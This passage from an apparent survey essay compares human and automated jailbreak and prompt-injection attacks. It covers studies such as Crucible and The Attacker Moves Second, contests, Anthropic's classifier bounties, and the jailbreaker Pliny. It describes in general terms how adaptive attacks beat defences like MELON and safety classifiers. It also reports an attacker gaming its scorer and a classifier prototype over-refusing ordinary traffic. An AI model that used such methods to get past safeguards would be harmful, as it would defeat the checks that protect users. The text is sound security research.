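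However, these were ordinary models, not the defended ones the testers had attacked. The testers had also used the target's replies to decide what to write, so the merged prompts still benefited from a conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got a similar result on the RR model with five Crescendo conversations they had written by hand. They trained a small classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. The classifier generally rated the final answer as less harmful when they included more of the earlier conversation, even though the answer's wording stayed the same. Pasting the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message made almost no difference, and the attack generally still worked. The accumulated text seems to matter more than its division into turns. An attacker would still have to get the replies through a conversation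 or write them.

### Conversation or extra attempts

Papers on later programs often report large gains from conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% within five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5). Real repeated attempts would probably succeed less often, but much of the gain could still come from having five chances.

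*SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes this argument about multi-turn attacks in general and recommends scoring only the final turn. Frequent judging also gives a program more chances to benefit from a judging error. X-Teaming, another automated multi-turn attack, stops when its judge rates a response as successful. When the researchers ran the same judge on those responses again, it reached the same verdict on only 92% of them.

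*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a better control, in which single-turn programs get roughly as many replies from the target as multi-turn ones. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limits every attack to ten exchanges, with no restarts. Some methods depended heavily on a larger budget, but Crescendo's results changed comparatively little, so its success does not come mainly from a longer search.

Using several turns helps some attacks much more than others. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to manipulate an AI agent that could use tools. The attacking model's peak success rate on the hardest tasks was 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with a single message, and it learned to write short prompts in both cases. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that authorise payments, one kind of attack succeeded in 112 of 2,183 attempts with several turns, but in only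 one of 2,184 with a single message. The number of turns made little difference in the other categories, so a high average success rate can depend on one technique.

*MultiBreak* (2026) finds that conversations expose more weaknesses than single prompts with the same harmful aims. However, different programs wrote the conversations and the single prompts, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the program used.

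### Whether programs caught up with people

The best available estimate of Pₘ for one of the original defences comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who ran automated Crescendo on the RR model. They ran the attack 20 times on each of ten harmful tasks, with up to ten turns and ten deleted refusals per run. It succeeded in 54.2% of runs, while people had succeeded on 51.7% of requests in the study by Li and colleagues. In earlier tests of circuit breakers, unfamiliar single-turn attacks had succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

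The two studies are not comparable enough to show whether conversation accounts for the entire gap on RR, which would mean that people had no advantage over a program that could converse. Crescendo was tested on ten tasks and the people on 240. Its success rate ranged from 7% to 94% depending on the task, so a different ten could have given a very different average. The human figure also allowed up to three testers per request, while the Crescendo figure is for single runs. According to an automated judge, Crescendo succeeded at every task at least once in 20 runs, but the researchers found that the judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success.

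Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test LAT, DERTA or CYGNET. ActorBreaker did well against the most resistant models in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, but Li's testers had not attacked any of those models.

Scale AI later built its own automated attacker. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), human red teamers jailbreak a capable model so that it will help attack others, and the rest of the process is automatic. Scale AI reported success on 93.0% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the attacker and 91.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites the work as evidence that the most capable model attackers perform as well as experienced people. However, GPT-4o lacked the defences tested in the 2024 study, so these rates do not show whether the attackers would have matched people against those defences. The rates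 also depend on a human jailbreak, without which the attacking model might have refused to help.

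## Two comparisons of people and programs that reached opposite results

Two studies from 2025 compared people and programs, with far more participants than Li and colleagues had, and reached opposite results. In April, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reported a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones. In October, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported that people broke all of the test scenarios, while a search program broke 69%. The two teams counted success very differently, and most of the disagreement disappears when the same rule is applied to both.

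### Crucible

Mulla and colleagues work at Dreadnode, a security company that runs Crucible, a free website of AI hacking puzzles. In each of the study's 30 puzzles, which Crucible calls challenges, the user tries to make a language model break a rule. The goal is usually to get a secret string called a flag, which may be in the system prompt or in a database the model can query. Users can type into a chat window or send requests from their own code, and the site provides sample code.

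The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users from February 2024 to March 2025. Most challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were weaker than the leading models of 2025.

The paper counts a pair of user and challenge as solved if the user gets the flag, however many attempts it took. Its introduction describes 69.5% and 47.6% as success rates for "attempts", but only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

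### How the study identified automation

The researchers had no record of who used a program, so they inferred it from behaviour. They divided each user's work into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if it had ten requests or fewer.

These rules left many sessions unlabelled. The team trained a classifier on the labelled ones, using features such as the number of requests and the regularity of their timing. They then had Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o review the sessions the classifier flagged as suspicious, and labelled a session automated if either model did. The final count was 868 of 19,823 sessions, or 4.4%, which is slightly odd because GPT-4o alone had flagged 881. Mulla and colleagues think their method probably mislabels some manual sessions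 as automated.

The study classed all of a user's work on a challenge as automated if it included even one automated session. Of the 347 user-challenge pairs in the automated group, 187, more than half, also included manual sessions. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the 160 purely automated pairs succeeded 76.9% of the time. The study therefore compares people who used programs with people who did not.

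The 5.2% figure is the share of user-challenge pairs that were automated, or 347 of the 6,627 pairs found by adding up the users on each challenge. The paper wrongly gives it as the share of users who automated in some places and as the share of attacks in others. The share of users who automated could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%, depending on how many challenges each of them automated. The share of attempts that were automated was probably much higher than 5.2%, since the most active user alone made 17.6% of all attempts.

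### Which challenges favoured automation

The automated group did better on 25 of the 30 challenges. The table shows some of the largest differences in each direction, along with three of the more popular challenges. The numbers of automated users are estimates from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Challenge | All users | Automated users | Automated success, % | Manual success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
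| turtle | 87 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| probe | 107 | 5 | 80 | 17 |
| puppeteer3 | 336 | 32 | 72 | 52 |
| bear4 | 492 | 39 | 95 | 84 |
| extractor | 831 | 15 | 27 | 33 |
| librarian | 82 | 4 | 25 | 41 |

The largest differences are each based on four or five automated users. The advantage on puppeteer3, where the user has to make the model print a particular text, is smaller but better supported.

Mulla and colleagues conclude that programs are best at systematic exploration and people at creative reasoning. They illustrate this with two successful sessions. In one, a program sent 614 requests for a hidden database table before a misspelling of the table's name worked. In the other, a person got a flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle game. The solving times do not fit this conclusion well. Manual solvers were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that the researchers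 class as systematic exploration, while automated solvers were faster by 12 minutes on those that connect the model to another system.

Across all challenges, the paper describes successful manual users as 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, but its medians of 1.5 minutes for manual work and 11.6 for automated work give a ratio of 7.7. Either figure mostly reflects who decided to automate. The researchers point out that someone who gets a flag in two minutes has no reason to write a program. They also measured time from a user's first submission to the successful one, including breaks. If a user tried by hand for an hour and then solved the challenge with a program in five minutes, it counted as a 65-minute automated solution.

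### Skill and persistence

Users chose their own methods, and the study did not adjust for skill. Users who automated their attacks had to know some programming and care enough about a challenge to write code for it, so they might have done better than average by hand too. A fairer test would assign methods at random, or at least compare each user's manual and automated results on similar challenges.

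Another selection effect that Mulla and colleagues discuss is that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard. This explains little of the overall gap. If the manual users had attempted the automated group's mix of challenges and kept their actual success rate on each one, they would have solved about 48%, almost the same as the reported 47.6%. However, users who turned to automation may have already failed by hand, in which case the study would understate the benefit of automation.

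Persistence is harder to separate from automation because long sessions were more likely to be classified as automated, while someone who tried three prompts and left was counted as having failed manually. Half of all users made no more than 18 attempts. The paper reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated average cannot apply to all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain almost twice as many attempts as the whole dataset, but the difference was clearly large.

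An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 472. Programs could therefore have done better on Crucible by making more attempts, even if their prompts were no better. Being able to make many attempts with little effort is a real advantage of automation, but the study does not show whether programs had any other.

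Dreadnode later gave Crucible challenges to language models working alone, which removed the problem of users choosing their own method. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 challenges, including some that did not involve language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 of the 70 (61%) at least once in ten runs, and 46.9% of its individual runs succeeded. The paper describes models as more than 5,000 times as fast as people on hard challenges. That ratio is a poor measure of effort if the human times include nights and weekends, as they did in the earlier study.

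### The attack loop in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out to show that researchers were testing defences too gently. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that all repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the defended system's responses, selects the most promising inputs and uses the results to update the next proposals. The team used four kinds of attacker:

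- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used against only one defence because they consider gradient methods unreliable on language models.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model with no safety training revised an input over five rounds. The program ran 32 of these sessions for each sample and adjusted the model's weights to favour what had worked. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
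- The search attack used an evolutionary algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new versions of earlier inputs at a time, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The program kept good candidates of different lengths and types so that it would not settle too early on one idea.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions after each submission, but did not know which defences were in place.

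Ten of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection. The team tested most of these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks such as reading a calendar. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected instructions, for example by sending an email.

Only two of the defences, RPO and circuit breakers, target jailbreaks. RPO adds protective text to the prompt. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and GCG 96%. Against circuit breakers, reinforcement learning succeeded 100% of the time, while Li and colleagues' human testers had managed 51.7%. The set-ups differed, but the comparison suggests that a program with enough feedback can beat a defence that had held up fairly well against people. The contest included neither jailbreak defence, so the study's own comparison of people and programs covers only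 prompt injection.

### Results by defence

The table gives the search attack's success rates, in per cent, on AgentDojo for two of the four target models. "Static" means a standard attack template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
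| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers for detecting attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions, the instructions probably came from the untrusted text.

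GPT-5 Mini resisted the static template without any defence. A developer who used that template to test a useless defence on this model would see an attack success rate of 0% and might credit the defence.

The abstract reports success rates above 90% for most defences, but this does not hold for every model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded at most 81% of the time against any defence in AgentDojo, and Spotlighting reduced its success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close the gap. PIGuard also gave Gemini some protection, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

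Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker considerably. Without this knowledge, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers told the program how MELON works, it found a way to make the agent behave differently in the two runs and succeeded 95% of the time.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score without showing a real weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

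### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a target model and a defence. Nasr and colleagues allowed the search up to 800 queries per scenario, and it broke 20 of the 29 (69%). People broke all 29, but a scenario counted as a human success if any one participant broke it. Usually fewer than 500 people attempted each scenario.

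Counting people collectively, so that a scenario is broken if anyone breaks it, greatly raises their success rate. Suppose that 500 people attack a scenario and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. Such a group would break all 29 scenarios 83% of the time.

Three contestants attempted every scenario. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than it. Three people are too few to show how a typical expert would compare, and the researchers note that participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

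The search ran only once per scenario. Results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped significantly. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, four runs would break 99% of them. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others.

They also describe people as more efficient, because a participant needed as few as 50 queries, while the search used up to 800. This comparison seems to count only the successful participant's queries. If 100 people each send 50 queries and one of them succeeds, the group has used 5,000.

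The contest's submission data cannot settle the question either. With a defence in place, between 0.0% and 43.7% of submissions succeeded, depending on the challenge and model. But contestants earned more points for shorter prompts, so they had a reason to keep submitting new versions after they had won. Against PromptGuard, another classifier, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it on five of the six models. This is probably because people put different amounts of effort into attacking the models with and without PromptGuard, rather than because PromptGuard made the models that much weaker.

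### Counting both studies the same way

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Crucible | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of success | One user on one challenge | One scenario |
| Target | Puzzles, mostly on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral | Defended agents, mostly on models from 2025 |
| People | Anyone who did not automate, including casual visitors | Contestants competing for prizes |
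| Programs | Users' own code, often combined with manual work | One evolutionary search |
| Budget | No fixed limit, but far more attempts in automated sessions | 800 queries for the search, no common limit for people |
| Pooling | None | People pooled, one run of the search |

Pooling is the easiest difference to test, because the Crucible paper gives results for each challenge. If a challenge counts as solved when anyone in a group solved it, manual users solved 28 of the 30 and automated users 29, which reduces automation's advantage from 22 percentage points to three. Even that may be too large, because the paper's text gives a manual solving time for one of the two challenges that its results list as never solved by hand.

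Counting people individually in the other study has a similar effect. Together, people beat the program by 31 points, but the best of the three who attempted everything beat it by only six, and the other two did worse than the program. Pooling people's results can therefore explain most of the apparent contradiction on its own.

Skill and budget probably explain much of the remaining difference. Crucible's manual group included many people who gave up quickly, while its automated group could write code and made many more attempts. In the contest, prizes gave strong attackers a reason to persist, and the result for people came from the best of hundreds. The targets may also matter. Trying hundreds of small variations may work better on an older model guarding a flag than on an agent with a defence designed to detect attacks. Neither study varied the target while keeping the attackers the same,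 so the size of this effect is unknown.

The two counting rules also suit different decisions. A company needs pooled results to learn whether anyone in a large crowd can break its product. To choose between hiring one tester and running one program, it needs individual results at equal cost, which neither study provides.

### The case for adaptive evaluation

Nasr and colleagues mainly argue that testing a defence with old prompts, or with a general attack that nobody has adapted to it, leaves out the attacker's response. Once a developer publishes or deploys a defence, an attacker can study it and respond. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. The argument does not depend on whether people or programs are better at attacking.

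They also point to the history of image classifiers, where simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Language model defences have an additional problem. Developers often train them on known attacks and test them on similar ones, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises those attacks.

An adaptive test can show that a defence is broken, but cannot prove that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try hard to break their own defences and make it easy for other people to test them by hand. They also warn developers against treating the paper's attacks as a new fixed target to train against.

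The standard is demanding because the researchers assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and many real attackers have less time or skill. A filter that stops only careless attackers can still be useful, as the researchers acknowledge for the classifiers they broke. Their success rates cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because they tested them on different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each.

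Several papers from 2026 repeat the exercise with mixed results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On a small Qwen3 model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, all of which Nasr and colleagues had attacked, looked strong in static tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Adaptive attacks again did much better than static ones, but their success rates were well below those in the original study. The target models and attack programs were different, so the defences may be no stronger than before.

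*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI agent that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was an output filter in ordinary application code, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A program can search a response for a known secret, but it has no equally simple way to recognise harmful advice, so this success may not carry over to most jailbreaks.

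Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted data. Injected text could not change the plan, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and similar systems against an attacker who knows the security policy and looks for ways around it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) extends adaptive testing to pop-ups designed to mislead web-browsing agents, with up to ten rounds of revision against each defence.

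### A program ahead of people in 2026

In the newest direct comparison, a program did much better than people. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to attack other models while those models learned to resist. They tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the program succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers on 13%.

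This comparison gave the program advantages that people had in the study by Nasr and colleagues. GPT-Red could try its attacks on the target and revise them before submitting one. The paper describes the result as an average success rate, so the 13% is probably not the share of scenarios that at least one person could break. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did much better once it could test its attacks. So part of GPT-Red's lead comes from access to the target and repeated attempts, although its training raised the success rate further.

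Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not produce. It also had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on other prompt injections, and the comparison with people did not cover jailbreaks.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human red teaming for prompt injection may be close to its limit. It cites success rates below 1% for attacks transferred from a public contest to recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people who could revise the attacks for the new models might do better.

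Their own program showed that the same models were still vulnerable. It runs 16 agents that share notes and can make 320 attempts in total. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, it succeeded on 99% of 100 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 34% against Argon itself. The goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and the researchers had switched off Google's external defences. In a separate test, they left those defences on and used a weaker attacking model and only 25 queries. The program then succeeded on six of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

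The results depended heavily on which model did the attacking. Within the first 150 attempts, Argon broke 13% of the scenarios when attacking itself, while three weaker Gemini models attacking it broke none. A developer who had tested Argon only with those three could have concluded that it was fully robust.

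## Contests, bounties and public jailbreakers

In 2023, contest organisers began offering prizes for jailbreaks, which people on Reddit and Discord had been writing for fun. The organisers also recorded failed attempts, which most forum posts left out, so their records show how many attempts a successful jailbreak takes.

### HackAPrompt

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. Each of its ten challenges gave a model a task, such as translation, and left a gap in the instructions for the contestant's text. Contestants had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, much as Goodside had done with GPT-3. They could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model from Google. The organisers chose a harmless phrase so that a program could check for it and nobody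 would produce anything dangerous. The contest therefore tested whether users could override an application's instructions, not get past safety training.

A successful prompt of n tokens earned d(100,000 − n) points, where d was the challenge's difficulty from 1 to 10. Prompts that worked on ChatGPT earned double. Cutting a 500-token prompt in half raised its score by only 0.25%, so length mattered mainly for ranking people who had solved the same challenges.

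Contestants solved nine of the challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have no solution. On the practice page, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts worked, compared with 83.2% of 41,596 prompts in the official entries, because people entered prompts that they had already got to work.

Most contestants wrote their prompts by hand, but some teams built software to share and test prompts, and partly automated shortening them. The prizes totalled $37,500. The winners received $5,000 in cash, $7,000 in sponsors' credits and a hat. The organisers published the prompts for other researchers to use.

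### The DEF CON event

In August 2023, the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas held a public red-teaming event with support from the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other developers supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and sent 164,208 messages, according to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Each winner received an Nvidia graphics processor.

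The organisers found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the entries for faulty mathematics, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. Participants submitted only 2,702 entries, about one for every six conversations, so these rates don't show how often conversations went wrong. Most of these errors were not jailbreaks, because developers don't train models to refuse arithmetic.

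The most successful strategies, such as asking for role play or a story, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The data can't rank the developers because the records did not identify whose model wrote each response, and some developers had supplied research models with little safety training. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary, which makes both points. The 2024 event used a single model and focused on how to report its flaws properly, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024).

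### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan AI, the company that made CYGNET, runs a website where people attack anonymous models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held there in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the attacker had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

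The contestants succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, for every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. The success rate per user session was 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for instructions hidden in data the agent read. The contest is therefore stronger evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks.

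Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too. The researchers tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks broke a model's rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attempts were enough to do so on nearly all behaviours for most models. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its robustness. Unlike the HackAPrompt organisers, the team planned to keep its ranking of models private to stop developers from training on the attacks and others from misusing them.

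### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic ran narrower tests to find out whether anyone could write a universal jailbreak for questions about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two safety classifiers that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude replies. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write example prompts and answers. The researchers have these translated or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the results.

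The output classifier works while Claude is still writing. After each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Let sₜ be the classifier's score at token t. In training, the researchers used the estimate

pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

and gradually raised ω from 0 to 1. The highest score so far is what matters in use, because the system cannot resume an answer after cutting it off. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, since only one token's score then affects each update.

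Anthropic tested the classifiers first in a private bounty programme and then in a public challenge:

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Forbidden questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
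| Participants who passed every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the bounty, "active" participants were those who had sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked, while in the challenge they were those who had passed at least one question.

### The private bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and chose the 405 participants from 800 applicants. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and smaller sums for partial ones. The payout comes to about $20 per hour of testing, based on hours that Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

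To judge an answer, they had a version of Claude without safeguards answer the same question and listed the key information in its responses. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as many points on this list as the unguarded model did on average. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

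An apparent universal jailbreak in one report depended on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because the classifier itself had worked, but a real attacker would still have obtained the information.

Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the scoring more than weaknesses in the classifiers. Participants reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or got very long answers that scored points because of their length. The reports may therefore contain less dangerous information than their scores suggest.

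To see which safeguard blocked the most attacks, the researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model without safety training and 14% on ordinary Claude. It fell to 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. A 16% rate is low for an unprotected model, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of so many questions. The classifiers still stopped nearly all the attacks in this sample that safety training had missed.

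The prototype resisted jailbreaks by refusing far too much, and would have blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so the bounty showed that strong resistance was possible, but not that a usable product could achieve it.

### The public challenge

The public challenge began on 3 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post with the same title as the paper, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Valen Tagliabue, a HackAPrompt winner, was the first. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, entering as a team, found the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. A third entrant's jailbreak was borderline universal, because it needed changes for some questions and had to supply parts of the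 last answer. The fourth got detailed answers to every question, but not with one general technique.

In all, 13,960 people tried the challenge, including those who passed no questions, and they spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic offered no money until the third day, when it announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later paid the other two successful entrants.

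Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack for two reasons. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while on a real service it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. All 339 active participants in the public challenge got at least one acceptable answer. However, the first question, which Willison quotes, was about safety precautions, so getting an answer to it may not have been very dangerous.

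Sharma and colleagues defend the focus on universal jailbreaks with a simple model. In it, making a weapon takes N steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the same rate as the researchers' most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6^N, or 0.6% for ten steps. The researchers call the model illustrative because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Willison's concern would carry more weight if an attacker could fill the gaps from a textbook or with partial answers.

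### Cheaper classifiers and stronger attacks

By the time of the public challenge, Anthropic had a more practical version of its classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and used 23.7% more computation than an unguarded model. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 4.4% with the classifiers and 86% without them, though the prompts were static and did not adapt to the classifiers.

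Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people attack the older design with thresholds suitable for real use. They also tested an "exchange classifier", which reads Claude's answer together with the user's prompt, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. A two-stage version ran a cheap classifier on everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a better one. Red teamers again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them:

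| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Red teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on every question against the older design, taking an average of 27 hours for each. The heavily restricted prototype had withstood thousands of hours of testing, probably in large part because it refused so readily.

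The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but the numbers are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The bounty programme found no vulnerabilities in the two-stage classifier, but outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort.

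The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it calculates a weighted sum of activations that Claude already produces. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used less than a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, which had used about 50% more than the older design. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

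Getting past the classifiers can also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

Automated search has since beaten deployed classifiers too. The UK AI Security Institute reported this in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* in February 2026, after informing Anthropic and OpenAI.

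Such attacks take much more effort than they once did. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute broke every leading model it tested, but that the time needed for some rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers seem to have put their strongest safeguards where they expect the worst harm.

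### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, the best-known public jailbreaker, has mostly stayed out of the developers' programmes. He is anonymous and takes his name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist. By May 2024, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, he had spent about a year jailbreaking models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In May 2023 he started a Discord server, BASI PROMPT1NG, where jailbreakers could pool their methods. It had 40,000 members by December 2025, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast with Pliny and a colleague known as John V.

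Pliny describes his aim as the "liberation" of AI models. He publishes his prompts, including templates meant to work on many models, and usually announces a new jailbreak on X soon after a model's release. On 6 August 2025, he posted a "jailbreak alert" for gpt-oss, OpenAI's new open-weight models, and claimed to have obtained answers about drugs, weapons and malware. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) notes that OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge, but Pliny published his result instead of submitting it privately.

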